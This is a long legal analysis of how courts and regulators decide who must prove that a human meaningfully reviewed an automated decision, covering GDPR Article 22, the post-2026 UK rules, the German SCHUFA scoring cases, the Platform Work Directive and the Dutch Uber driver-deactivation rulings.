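# Proving That a Human Really Reviewed an Automated Decision: Burden of Proof and Evidence

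## What has to be proved when an organisation says a human decided

Human review of an automated decision means that a person examines a machine's output, either before it takes effect or after someone complains about it. Many laws are stricter about decisions that a machine makes alone, so banks, employers, welfare offices and online platforms have good reason to say that their staff reviewed the software's output. Sometimes that is true, but sometimes an employee clicked through a list of results without reading them. The difference can be expensive. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's regulators, reports in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million in October 2026 over fully automated deactivations of drivers and poor information about them, and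 that Uber has appealed.

The legal question is whether the human reviewer had a real say in the outcome. On its own, a signature or a click shows only that somebody was present.

### From the machine's flag to the letter

In an invented but ordinary case, a tenant receives housing benefit from a city whose software compares every claim with other records and gives it a fraud score. Her address field is empty because she lives at a protected address, but the software cannot distinguish a protected address from a concealed one. Her score passes the city's threshold, and the system flags the claim. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) on how to organise human review, gives such an empty field as an example of something that an algorithm misreads and a person can correct.

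No reviewer has taken part so far. People chose the data and set the threshold, but this design work is not enough. The British data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains in *Meaningful human involvement* that this is because such work happens long before anyone decides about a particular person, and so cannot change that person's result.

The claim now joins a queue, where review can become nominal before anyone opens a file. The ICO describes a recruiting manager whose software marks job candidates green, amber or red. She is trained to review all the scores, but in practice she concentrates on the greens, may look at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated decisions, although a human clicked on every one. Because the same manager using the same tool can review some candidates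 and not others, an employer who proves that it has reviewers has proved little about any one applicant.

Suppose the reviewer's screen displays the tenant's name, a score in red and two buttons. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warned that red can suggest guilt, that people anchor on what they see first, and that a bare number such as 0.5 means little without an explanation of where it came from. An equally diligent officer could do far more with a screen that showed the empty address field as the reason for the flag and let the officer correct the record or contact the tenant.

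The officer then presses "confirm". If the system stores only the confirmation, the entry looks the same whether she spent ten minutes on the file or two seconds. She may also have seen the mistake and been unable to act on it. In one of the Dutch regulator's examples, a manager notices at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has told him how to change anything in the system.

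Finally, the tenant receives a letter saying that her payments will stop and that an officer has reviewed her file. She has no other evidence that the review took place.

### Review as a way out, and review as a duty

Organisations make this claim in two different legal settings, and the consequences of failing to prove it differ.

Human review can take a decision outside a rule on solely automated decisions. The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has given explicit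 consent. The Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board, read the article as a prohibition, which protects people whether or not they invoke it. Rijo notes that the European Commission later tried to change that reading.

An organisation that wants to avoid the prohibition has an incentive to put a person somewhere in the process. The Working Party warned in its guidelines that a controller (the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data) cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", a passage the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes at the start of its draft. Similarly, under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

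A final human decision may not be enough, even if the reviewer does her job. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision when the bank that receives it "draws strongly" on it. For flags like the tenant's, the Dutch regulator has emphasised what happens afterwards. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that public bodies may select risky cases automatically without a specific law, provided that they have dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand and that a person then meaningfully assesses the case. One condition in its August 2025 letter about such selections is that significant consequences for the person concerned begin only after that assessment (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025).

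In the other setting, the law requires the review. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, Article 22(3) entitles the person to obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to a 2025 article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, Article 17 of the EU's copyright directive brings people back into the largely automated moderation of online platforms. The article questions how much the right to human intervention achieves, since a reviewer's mere presence may be largely symbolic.

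The two settings lead to different disputes in the tenant's case. If the city says that an officer decided before the payments stopped but cannot prove it, the decision was solely automated, and the city needs one of the exceptions to make it lawful. If the city admits that the software stopped the payments under a law that allows this, the dispute is about whether anyone reconsidered the decision when she objected, or whether a second employee confirmed the first result without reading it. The British reform has made the second kind of dispute more likely, because the UK now permits most significant automated decisions as long as the organisation applies safeguards. The ICO accordingly lets employers either ensure meaningful human involvement in each decision about each candidate, or accept that they are automating and provide the safeguards.

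Most of the disputed facts are the same in either setting. The Dutch regulator wrote its draft for Article 22(1), but considers the components it describes relevant to review under Article 22(3) too.

### Turning "meaningful" into facts

Nobody can directly prove that human involvement was "meaningful". The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concedes that the term still lacks a full definition. The ICO asks whether a human can exercise real influence over the decision before it applies, with the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, instead says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that involvement is meaningful if it improves the quality of the decisions. That is harder to show, since a reviewer may have full authority and work carefully but still make the results worse. A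 court or regulator can use only the few plainer facts that these definitions contain.

The organisation has to prove, among other things, that the reviewer could have changed the outcome. It is easier to show that reviewers had written authority to do so than that they felt free to use it. The EDPS observes that people may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right, so staff may not dare to override it even when their job description allows them to.

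The reviewer also needs information, time and competence. Wagner and colleagues (Wagner 2025) ask what options the reviewer has, what data she can see, whether she has enough time, and what accountability comes with her decision. The Dutch regulator also asks whether reviewers know more than the algorithm does. In its example, software flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but the reviewer can see from the calendar that he was at the dentist. Without access to the calendar, she could only have agreed with the software. According to *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, the Spanish data protection agency took the view in 2024 that any assessment of human intervention must consider the reviewers' qualifications and diligence.

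Another question is whether the reviewer looked at this particular case with an open mind. People who examine a case can still defer to the software, a tendency known as automation bias. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among those with experience. In the EDPS's view, a decision becomes in effect automated when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it.

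Lastly, reviewers should sometimes have disagreed with the algorithm. The Dutch regulator considers it important that they are allowed to overrule it and do so when necessary. "When necessary" matters because a reviewer who never overrules an accurate system may be doing nothing wrong.

These facts need different kinds of proof. Authority, information and working time are standing arrangements, so an organisation can document them once for all its reviewers, though the documents may not match the practice. To prove that an officer read the tenant's file, the city needs evidence of what the officer did in a few minutes on one day. Disagreement shows up only across many cases, so the city could prove that its officers reject 12% of flags and still have no evidence that anyone read her file.

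### What the Dutch regulator suggests measuring

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens has gone further than most in turning these ideas into things an organisation can check. It published draft guidance for consultation in March 2025 and the final version in July. In its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), it grouped the factors under people; technology and design; process; and governance, and said that intervention must be more than symbolic. Digital Policy Alert, in *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, summarises the final text as calling for manageable workloads, real authority to override, documented policies, and continuing monitoring with metrics that include override rates.

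The simplest measurement in the March draft is the override rate, the share of the machine's outputs that reviewers change. The regulator regards it as a starting point for further investigation. The draft also covers how long reviewers usually take, how many cases they assess in a day, and whether they must reach a minimum number. It suggests timing reviews by going through the process several times with the reviewers, using synthetic data if necessary. It gives no ideal time, because that depends on the decision and on what is at stake for the person.

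Other suggestions test the reviewers more directly. An organisation can insert deliberately wrong outputs, a test the regulator calls mystery shopping. It can have reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer and compare the two. It can also mix randomly chosen people into a queue of flagged ones, so that reviewers cannot assume everyone in the queue was flagged. It can count complaints, objections and requests for human intervention from the people affected. The regulator warns that reviewers who feel watched may become less willing to question the algorithm.

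The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists much the same figures for EU institutions, including override frequency, error detection rates and a maximum workload for each shift. It also proposes that two people independently check decisions with serious effects, that institutions record how often the two disagree, and that auditors sample the decision logs, for instance a tenth of them.

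Neither document sets an override rate or a review time that determines whether human review was real. The Dutch regulator states that its draft is not a checklist, and the EDPS states that its list is not a formal compliance test. *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the regulator's summary of the Dutch consultation, reports that several respondents asked what legal status the draft would have. A low override rate or a short review time is therefore evidence from which a court or regulator may draw a conclusion, and the organisation can try to explain it.

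### When the evidence leaves the question open

Suppose the tenant takes the city to court. The city produces a log entry with an officer's user number, a time and the word "confirmed". The officer remembers nothing about the file. The tenant argues that nobody could have read it, because one phone call would have explained the empty field. The judge finds the two accounts equally likely.

The burden of proof settles such a case. This rule determines which side loses if a fact remains unproved. On the same evidence, the tenant wins on this point if the city carries the burden and loses if she does.

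The burden of production is a more limited duty to put forward some evidence on a point, and it can move back and forth during a case. If the tenant showed that the officer confirmed 400 flags that day, the city would have to produce evidence in reply, perhaps the officer's notes or a record of the documents she opened, or risk losing the point. The standard of proof is how certain the judge must be. In most English and American civil cases it is "more likely than not", so the side with the burden of proof loses if the two accounts are equally likely.

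These rules matter so much here because the city holds the logs, the staffing figures, the instructions to officers and the design of the screen, while the tenant has only a letter. She may not even know that software was involved. Rijo writes that most people discover an automated decision by using their legal right of access to their data.

But the city has a difficulty too, because an officer who reads a file carefully and agrees with the machine may leave the same record as one who never opened it. Asking her months later is of limited use, since she has probably handled thousands of files in the meantime and has her own reasons to say she read them all. If the city stored only its officers' confirmations, it could be unable to prove that they reviewed the files properly, even if they did. Participants in an ICO roundtable on automated recruitment said that a key challenge was demonstrating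 that human involvement was not tokenistic.

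## Who must prove it under European and British data protection law

The GDPR does not state who must prove that a person reviewed a decision. The closest provision is the accountability principle in Article 5(2), which makes the controller responsible for complying with the basic principles of data protection, including lawfulness and transparency, and requires it to "be able to demonstrate" that it complies. Article 24 extends this duty to the rest of the regulation, including Article 22. A city that says its officers review every fraud flag must therefore be able to show that they do.

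A duty to be able to demonstrate something does not by itself create a burden of proof in court. A company might breach the duty, be fined for poor records, and still win a lawsuit because the claimant could not prove her case. The argument that the controller also carries the burden in court relies on Court of Justice rulings about other parts of the GDPR.

### Accountability as a rule about proof

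In 2022 the Court ruled on a request by the Latvian tax authority for data about people who had advertised cars on a website (C-175/20). The Court relied on Article 5(2) in holding that the authority had to be able to show it had tried to collect no more data than it needed.

The Court went further in December 2023, in a claim for damages (C-340/21). Hackers had taken data on millions of people from the Bulgarian tax agency, and one of those people sued the agency. The Court held that the agency, not the claimant, had to prove whether its security measures were appropriate. It derived this from Articles 5(2) and 24, neither of which is specific to security.

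National courts also place the burden of proof on companies in disputes about consent. ADVANT Beiten's *Privacy Ticker August 2026* (2026) reports that the administrative court in Düsseldorf ruled that a company must prove people consented to its marketing emails. Consent is an easier case, however, because Article 7(1) expressly requires the controller to be able to demonstrate it.

In each of these disputes the controller relied on its own actions, which it was far better placed than anyone else to prove. The same is true of human review. If the tenant had the burden of proof, she would have to show that no review took place in an office she has never entered.

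### Whether the rule reaches Article 22

The burden of proof is harder to assign under Article 22 than in a dispute over security measures. Every controller must have security measures, so the dispute in the Bulgarian case was about whether the agency's were good enough. Article 22, however, applies only when a decision is solely automated. A bank that says an employee refused the loan is denying that the article applies, and a person who relies on a rule usually has to show that it covers her case.

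Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, argues that the SCHUFA ruling settled a long dispute among scholars by treating Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, so controllers must justify automated decisions. A minority, including Tosoni and Thouvenin, had read it as a right that people must invoke. The prohibition helps a claimant once it is clear that software made the decision, because the controller must then prove that an exception applies, such as the claimant's consent. It helps less when the controller insists that an employee decided.

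In *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), the Nuremberg higher regional court (OLG Nürnberg) placed the burden of proof on a claimant suing a credit agency. It applied the ordinary rule of German civil procedure, under which each side must set out, and if necessary prove, the facts that help its case. The court found nothing in the wording or purpose of the relevant provisions that displaced this rule. It did not discuss the accountability principle at that point, which weakens its reasoning.

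German courts soften the ordinary rule with a secondary burden of explanation (*sekundäre Darlegungslast*). If the claimant cannot know what happened inside the defendant's business and the defendant can easily explain it, the defendant must give details, or the court will accept the claimant's account. The Nuremberg court refused to apply this burden to the credit agency because the agency knew as little as the claimant about how its customers reached their decisions. That reason would not help a bank sued over its own refusal, or a city that employs the officer who pressed "confirm".

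When an organisation takes a decision itself, the early stages of a case may look much the same whichever argument the court accepts. The claimant shows that the organisation used software to assess her and that the outcome affected her significantly, and the organisation has to explain what its reviewer did. If the evidence is still evenly balanced at the end, the organisation loses if accountability places the burden of proof on it, but wins if it only had to give an explanation. Dutch courts faced the same imbalance of information in the claims of Uber's deactivated drivers.

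The OLG Nürnberg also set a fairly low threshold for human review. The reviewer must be responsible for the decision in substance and have the necessary information and competence, but the court considers it enough for her to pick out the implausible results. That could be much easier for an organisation to prove than a careful reading of every file.

### SCHUFA and the bank's reliance on the score

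The burden is harder to place when one company calculates a score and another refuses the contract. In the SCHUFA case, a lender turned a woman down after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA to explain her score, it told her in general terms how scoring works but withheld the details, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The administrative court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the Court of Justice, as the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* records.

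The Court held that the score is itself the decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because the agency that knew the score's logic would have had no decision to answer for, leaving the bank to answer for the score without knowing that logic.

The Court of Justice started from the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases when the score is too low, so it did not have to decide how to prove strong reliance. Later claimants had to prove that reliance themselves, and German courts disagreed about how much they had to show.

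In July 2022 the agency had reported the Nuremberg claimant to three lenders as a "very critical risk" and put the probability that he would pay at 1.93% or 3.92%. He argued that, in common experience, people with such poor scores do not get credit. The OLG Nürnberg agreed that their chances are often low but did not accept this as proof of what had happened to him. The bank that refused him an overdraft had also learned of two payment defaults and an entry in the public register of debtors, which could have been reason enough to refuse him. A second lender, which refused to finance a property, had received the register entries but no score. The court added that lenders look at income and assets, about which the agency had no information.

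Two months earlier, the regional court in Bayreuth had taken nearly the opposite approach. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a series of banks had refused the claimant consumer loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, mostly without giving reasons. The court presumed that the lenders had relied on her scores, because they had paid for them, and left it to the agency to rebut this. The court considered it highly unusual for a lender in a largely automated mass business to look again at an individual applicant after a bad score. It would expect lenders to treat the score as one factor among several only for considerably larger loans.

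The claimant in Bayreuth still had to show that each lender had refused her. The judge went through the agency's own list of inquiries with her, date by date, and she dropped the entries she could not explain. The agency said only that it did not know about the refusals. The court doubted whether it could say this, because the lenders were its own customers and it could have asked them. The court awarded her €3,000 in damages.

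The loans may explain some of the disagreement, since a bank has more reason to examine a mortgage application than one for €2,500. But the courts also treated similar evidence differently. Both agencies had instructed their customers by contract not to decide automatically on the score. The Nuremberg court counted this in the agency's favour. In Bayreuth it made no difference, because the agency offered no evidence of how its customers actually decided. The Bayreuth approach seems sounder, since a bank's contractual promise is weak evidence of how its staff handle loan applications.

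The appeal courts are also divided. According to Willecke (2026), in *IT & Data Protection Update Germany 1/2026*, the higher regional court in Stuttgart held that SCHUFA-style scoring is profiling but not an Article 22 decision, because the other party to the contract makes the actual decision. The court expressly departed from rulings by the higher regional court in Dresden. The update advised companies to make sure scores are "demonstrably" only one factor among several.

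On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, set aside the Dresden judgments in four cases. Hesse (2026) explains in *SCHUFA vor Gericht* that consumers now generally need to show only that a company received their score and decided against them at around the same time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Hubrig (2026) compares this to inferring that lightning caused the thunder that followed it.

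Hubrig describes the presumption as a reversal of the burden of proof, but that may go too far. German courts use factual presumptions in different ways. Some only require the other side to raise serious doubt, while others require it to prove the opposite. The difference would matter most to a lender with poor records. The Dresden court may have to address the point because it must now hear all four cases again, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026).

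A claimant can often establish the basis for the presumption with a table of the scores SCHUFA sent out and a refusal letter. SCHUFA had already given the four claimants such tables, covering the previous twelve months, according to *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026). If the table names the recipient, as the one in Bayreuth did, it shows who received the score and when, and the letter shows that the application was refused. Someone who waits more than a year before asking for the table may find the entry missing.

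To rebut the presumption, the agency would need evidence that someone at the bank weighed other information, such as the applicant's income or an earlier default. The bank holds this evidence of human review, so agencies have a new reason to ask their customers to record how they used a score. The presumption cannot apply if the bank never received a score, as with the Nuremberg claimant's property loan.

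The BGH gave consumers less than the Dresden court had. Hubrig objects that people can now demand details of how SCHUFA weights their data only if they have suffered a concrete disadvantage, not just because they want to know. In Austria, too, people have a right to an explanation only if there was an Article 22 decision. The VwGH (2026), Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, requires the score to have decisively guided the third party's conduct. Without some easing of proof, such as the German presumption, this requirement is circular, because a person would have to prove the bank's reliance on the score to get the information that might help her prove it.

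Hubrig argues that the October rulings still matter because the BGH was interpreting the GDPR itself. Some people thought they mattered only to an old dispute, since they concerned information that SCHUFA gave out in 2023, SCHUFA has been introducing a new score, and a new German provision on scoring, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, took effect on 20 November 2026. The presumption exists because outsiders cannot see how a company reaches its decisions. That reason applies equally to someone like the tenant, whose city both calculates the score and acts on it. A court might not extend the presumption to her, though, because the city could at least produce its own officer.

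A claimant who proves an Article 22 breach may still receive no compensation. In BGH's *Datenschutzgrundverordnung* (2025), a case about an unlawful negative report to SCHUFA, the person affected had to show he had suffered non-material damage. Different sides can therefore bear the burden of proof for different parts of the same claim.

### Orders and fines

When someone complains to a regulator instead of suing, the authority investigates the facts itself. The complainant must describe what happened to her but need not prove how a company's staff behaved. In August 2024 the campaign group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a man whom an energy supplier had rejected over his credit rating. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, the authority found in September 2025 that the credit agency KSV1870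 had taken prohibited automated decisions by calculating and passing on its risk indicators. The authority restricted the processing immediately and ordered the agency and the energy supplier to disclose more information.

If the company challenges such a measure in court, the authority has to defend it, but the accountability principle still works against the company. A Berlin ruling of 28 May 2026 shows how, although the case was not decided on Article 22. According to PPC Land's *Solar firm loses GDPR fight over Schufa checks run before site visits*, a company that leased solar panels or sold them in instalments checked customers' SCHUFA scores before sending a technician to inspect the roof. Its privacy policy stated that the check came later. After the company rejected a man because of his score, the Berlin regulator reprimanded it, and the company sued.

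The company argued that it needed the check to prepare a contract. The administrative court accepted that a firm offering credit for 20 to 25 years may want to know whether its customers can pay. But the company had to show that the early check was objectively indispensable, and it could not, partly because it had previously run the check after the visit. Past practice could also count against an organisation that says its officers cannot review flags more closely if they used to do so.

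The court was strict with the regulator as well. It refused to consider the regulator's argument that the whole sales process upset the balance of power between company and customer, because the argument was not part of the original reprimand and first appeared in the regulator's written defence. A regulator that suspects sham review should therefore say so in its decision.

The case also shows how hard it can be to classify a refusal. The company's review department followed written guidelines that covered negative credit entries, home ownership and technical feasibility as well as the score, which suggests that a person weighed several factors. Yet the company told the man it had rejected him because of his SCHUFA score. If the dispute had been about Article 22, each side would have had a document in its favour.

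An authority has to do more to impose a fine. It must establish the infringement, and the Court of Justice held in December 2023, in a case about the German property company Deutsche Wohnen, that an authority may fine a controller only if the infringement was intentional or negligent. The accused company has a right to be heard, to see the case against it and to go to court. If a fine is punitive enough to count as criminal, the presumption of innocence also applies, so a court should not uphold the fine merely because the company failed to clear up a doubt.

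This creates a tension with the accountability principle, under which the company is expected to have the proof. An authority can partly avoid the tension by its choice of charge. Fining a city for taking solely automated decisions would require evidence that officers did not really review the files, but fining it for being unable to demonstrate lawful processing might require little more than the empty log. The tenant would learn less from the second charge about what happened to her.

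Courts can also reduce fines considerably. In June 2026 a Berlin court upheld the finding against Deutsche Wohnen but cut the fine from €14.5 million to €900,000. *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction* (Lauwereys, 2026) reports that the court took into account the company's cooperation and its work on a technical solution. Evidence that an organisation was improving its review process could therefore reduce a fine even if it did not disprove the infringement.

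### The British rules since February 2026

The UK replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Article 22A defines solely automated decisions, and Article 22B restricts those that use special category data, such as data on health or ethnicity. Article 22C requires safeguards for all significant automated decisions, and Article 22D lets ministers add detail by regulation. The ICO describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington.

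None of the four articles specifies who must prove that a person was involved. The UK GDPR keeps the accountability principle, so the argument from Articles 5(2) and 24 can also be made in British courts. Those courts may consider the Court of Justice's rulings in C-175/20, C-340/21 and SCHUFA but do not have to follow them, because all three came after Brexit.

The British reform has changed the consequences for an organisation that cannot prove a human really reviewed its decision. In the EU, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. In Britain, a bank may usually automate the decision, but it must tell the customer about it and enable her to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A bank that believed its staff were deciding will probably not have done all of this. The consequences are closer to those in the EU for decisions based on special category data,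 because Article 22B forbids most of them unless the organisation meets one of the article's conditions.

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May. Its criteria for meaningful involvement resemble those in the ICO's other guidance. But in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO also expects the reviewer to apply these criteria to every decision about someone. Spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. This is stricter than the Nuremberg court's view that a reviewer may simply pick out implausible results, and it requires evidence about every case.

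The draft tells organisations that they "should keep a record of how the human was involved in the decision". In its guidance, the ICO uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for what it expects unless an organisation can show that another approach also complies. A missing record would therefore not decide a case, but the organisation would have to demonstrate the review in some other way.

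The companion page, ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), distinguishes human involvement, which takes place before a decision takes effect, from human intervention, which a person can request afterwards. The reviewer needs much the same authority and competence in both, and the ICO wants a record of both. For interventions, it also expects organisations to give the reviewer the original data and anything new the person has sent in, and to monitor how often reviewers change the outcome. An organisation normally has one month to act on a request. It cannot use a careful intervention to prove that someone reviewed the decision before it took effect.

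Many disputes will depend on how organisations classify their own systems. In the ICO's research on recruitment, employers often said that their tools only supported human decisions, but the regulator saw little meaningful human involvement.

The *Data Protection Act 2018* (2018) has parallel rules for policing, where proof matters even more. An authority may withhold the usual safeguards, including notifying the person of the decision, for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If it does, it must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person may never learn that there was a decision to challenge, so an inspector would have to rely almost entirely on the authority's own records to check whether it was reconsidered.

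Ministers could remove some of these disputes. Under the *Data Protection Act 2018*, they can specify by regulation when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful, and Article 22D gives them the same power for other organisations. If they specified, for example, that a reviewer who sees only a score is not meaningfully involved, a claimant would need to prove only what the reviewer was shown.

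### The proposed Article 22 and the Platform Work Directive

The European Commission proposed its own change to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package of amendments. The new wording would drop the "right not to be subject to" an automated decision and list the circumstances in which a controller may take one. The three exceptions would remain, but under the contract exception a controller could automate a decision even if a person could have taken it. The existing text applies until the European Parliament and the Council adopt a change.

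The proposal's list of permitted cases would make it clearer that the controller must justify an automated decision. But the proposal would also make it easier for a bank to rely on the contract exception, so the bank would have less reason to claim that an employee had decided. More disputes would then concern the safeguards after the decision, as in the UK, and fewer would concern what happened before it.

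EU law has moved in the other direction for people who work through apps such as Uber or Deliveroo. Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Neither a contract nor the worker's consent exempts a platform from this rule, so the central question becomes whether a person really made the decision.

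The directive also requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the software, and the directive protects them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. This protection addresses the fear of overriding that the EDPS described. A worker can also use these requirements to ask who reviewed the decision, what training the reviewer had, and what happened to colleagues who disagreed with the system.

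Under Article 11, the platform must give the worker written reasons for such a decision no later than the day it takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks, with precise and adequate reasons. The worker then has two documents to compare with the platform's logs. A reply that repeats the first letter word for word would be a reason to ask for the records, although it would not prove that nobody had looked again.

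The directive's explicit rule on the burden of proof concerns employment status. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes an employment relationship unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive does not similarly presume that software made a decision to close an account. But courts and authorities can order the platform to disclose relevant evidence in its control, and a worker can still invoke the accountability principle because the GDPR applies alongside the directive.

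## Uber's deactivated drivers: the court rulings and the 2026 fine

Uber gave two Amsterdam courts much the same account of how it deactivated drivers for fraud. Software flagged a driver, a specialist team investigated, and two employees had to agree before the company closed the account. In March 2021 the district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention. In April 2023 the court of appeal expected Uber to back up its description, and rejected it for three of the four drivers in the case.

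### A judgment without a defence

Uber had lost an earlier case by default on 24 February 2021 because it offered no defence. In a default judgment, a Dutch court grants the claim unless it considers the claim unlawful or unfounded, so the drivers did not have to prove how Uber had reached its decisions. Zwenne (2022), in *Big data, artificiële intelligentie & AVG*, quotes the order, in which the court declared that Uber had decided solely by automated processing that the drivers had broken its terms or committed fraud, and annulled the decisions. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court gave Uber a week to restore the accounts and ordered it to pay €3,536.89 in costs.

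The judgment is weak evidence of how Uber's system worked. Uber had not told the court about a team of reviewers, so the court did not consider whether the team did anything. If the tenant's city failed to answer her claim, she could win in the same way without learning whether an officer had read her file.

### The two-person rule in March 2021

In a separate case two weeks later, Uber did explain how it handled suspected fraud. According to the ruling of 11 March, as quoted by Zwenne, Uber's software looked for signs of fraud. Depending on how serious or prolonged the activity was, the driver received a warning or a risk team employee opened an investigation. Internal protocols listed the signs of different kinds of fraud. The employee had to examine the signal and the surrounding facts, and could also consider anything else they thought relevant from experience. If the employee found a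 consistent pattern of fraud, Uber could deactivate the account, but only if two members of the team agreed. If they disagreed, a third member investigated.

The Dutch law firm De Clercq notes that the court found "meaningful human intervention" on the basis of this explanation. The drivers had not contested the explanation. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out in *The Ola & Uber judgments* (2021) that Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven. Uber therefore did not need to produce any case files.

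Uber had described how a deactivation was supposed to happen, but this did not show that two employees had opened any particular driver's file or had ever disagreed with the software. The drivers could not observe the risk team's work, but they could have disputed Uber's account and asked for the files. Gellert and colleagues thought the case "clear-cut" because a whole team made the decisions, but the appeal suggests that it was clear-cut only because nobody had questioned what the team did.

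The drivers' silence also hurt their request that Uber explain the logic of its algorithm. The court refused the request because it had found no solely automated decision. With that explanation, the drivers might have been able to challenge Uber's account of the review.

The court dealt separately with temporary blocks. Uber explained at the hearing that, after a fraud signal, drivers could not use the app until they contacted an employee. The court concluded that the software imposed these blocks without human involvement. But because access returned as soon as the driver made contact, it held that the blocks had no lasting effect and were not significant enough for Article 22 to apply.

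In two other rulings from the same month, the court likewise left it to drivers to show that an automated decision affected them significantly. Gellert and colleagues report that Uber drivers had not adequately explained why automated matching with passengers had such an effect. Drivers for Ola, a similar company, succeeded only in challenging automatic pay deductions for rides that the system treated as invalid. A driver could therefore prove that no human took part in a decision and still lose for lack of evidence that it affected them significantly.

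### What the court of appeal found missing

The court of appeal ruled on 4 April 2023 (ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023:793). BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm commentary, describes a defence close to the one that had succeeded in 2021. Uber said that its ERAF software used dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two members of the risk team then made the final decision under protocols that required them to look beyond the software's information. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the team worked in Kraków, and Uber claimed that it had investigated every case manually.

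The drivers argued that no meaningful human intervention had taken place. The court held that Uber had not shown its employees' work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Taken together, the two commentaries identify four things that Uber had failed to supply:

- an explanation of how its employees had influenced the decisions about three of the drivers
- evidence that anyone had contacted those three or otherwise let them give their side
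- examples of drivers with whom the team had spoken, after a warning and a temporary block, before making a final decision
- figures showing how often this had happened

Only Uber could have supplied most of this. It could also have reported how many cases went to a third employee, which happened whenever the first two disagreed. That number would have given the court some idea of whether reviewers formed their own views, since requiring two employees to agree adds no scrutiny if both simply accept what the software suggests. If no case had gone to a third employee in several years, the two-person rule would have looked much weaker.

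The fourth driver lost. Uber stated that it had interviewed this driver before the deactivation, and the driver did not dispute it. The court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible. BDK Advokati adds that Uber's message to this driver described the conduct that led to the deactivation, while its messages to the other three gave no specifics.

An interview is useful evidence partly because the driver knows whether it took place, and drivers can seldom confirm or deny anything else about a review first-hand. But an employee may interview a driver with no intention of changing the outcome, and a careful reviewer may be able to confirm or rule out fraud from trip data alone. A company that reads the ruling as requiring a phone call could end up making scripted calls that don't affect its decisions.

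### Whether the court reversed the burden of proof

Dutch law starts from much the same rule as German law. Under Article 150 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure, a party that relies on facts must prove them, unless a special rule or the requirements of reasonableness and fairness lead to a different result. Zwenne (2023) contrasts this rule with the accountability principle in slides for a data protection course, *collectieve acties over de Avg & UAvg*, and asks whether the court of appeal partly reversed the burden of proof.

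Three weeks before the appeal ruling, the Amsterdam district court had placed the burden of proof on the controller in a collective action against Facebook. Zwenne quotes the court's reasoning that Facebook Ireland had to prove it had properly informed its users, because the relevant facts lay mainly within its own domain. But the court expected the claimants to show that two other Facebook companies shared responsibility for the processing, and found the claimants too vague on this point.

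A dispute over human review has something in common with both parts of the Facebook ruling, because the company holds the facts but the claimant relies on Article 22.

The court of appeal may not have had to decide who carried the burden of proof. As BDK Advokati describes the ruling, Uber had not explained enough about its employees' part in the decisions. Uber therefore failed to answer the drivers' claim properly, which is much like failing to meet the secondary burden of explanation in German law. It would have lost on that ground whichever side carried the burden of proof.

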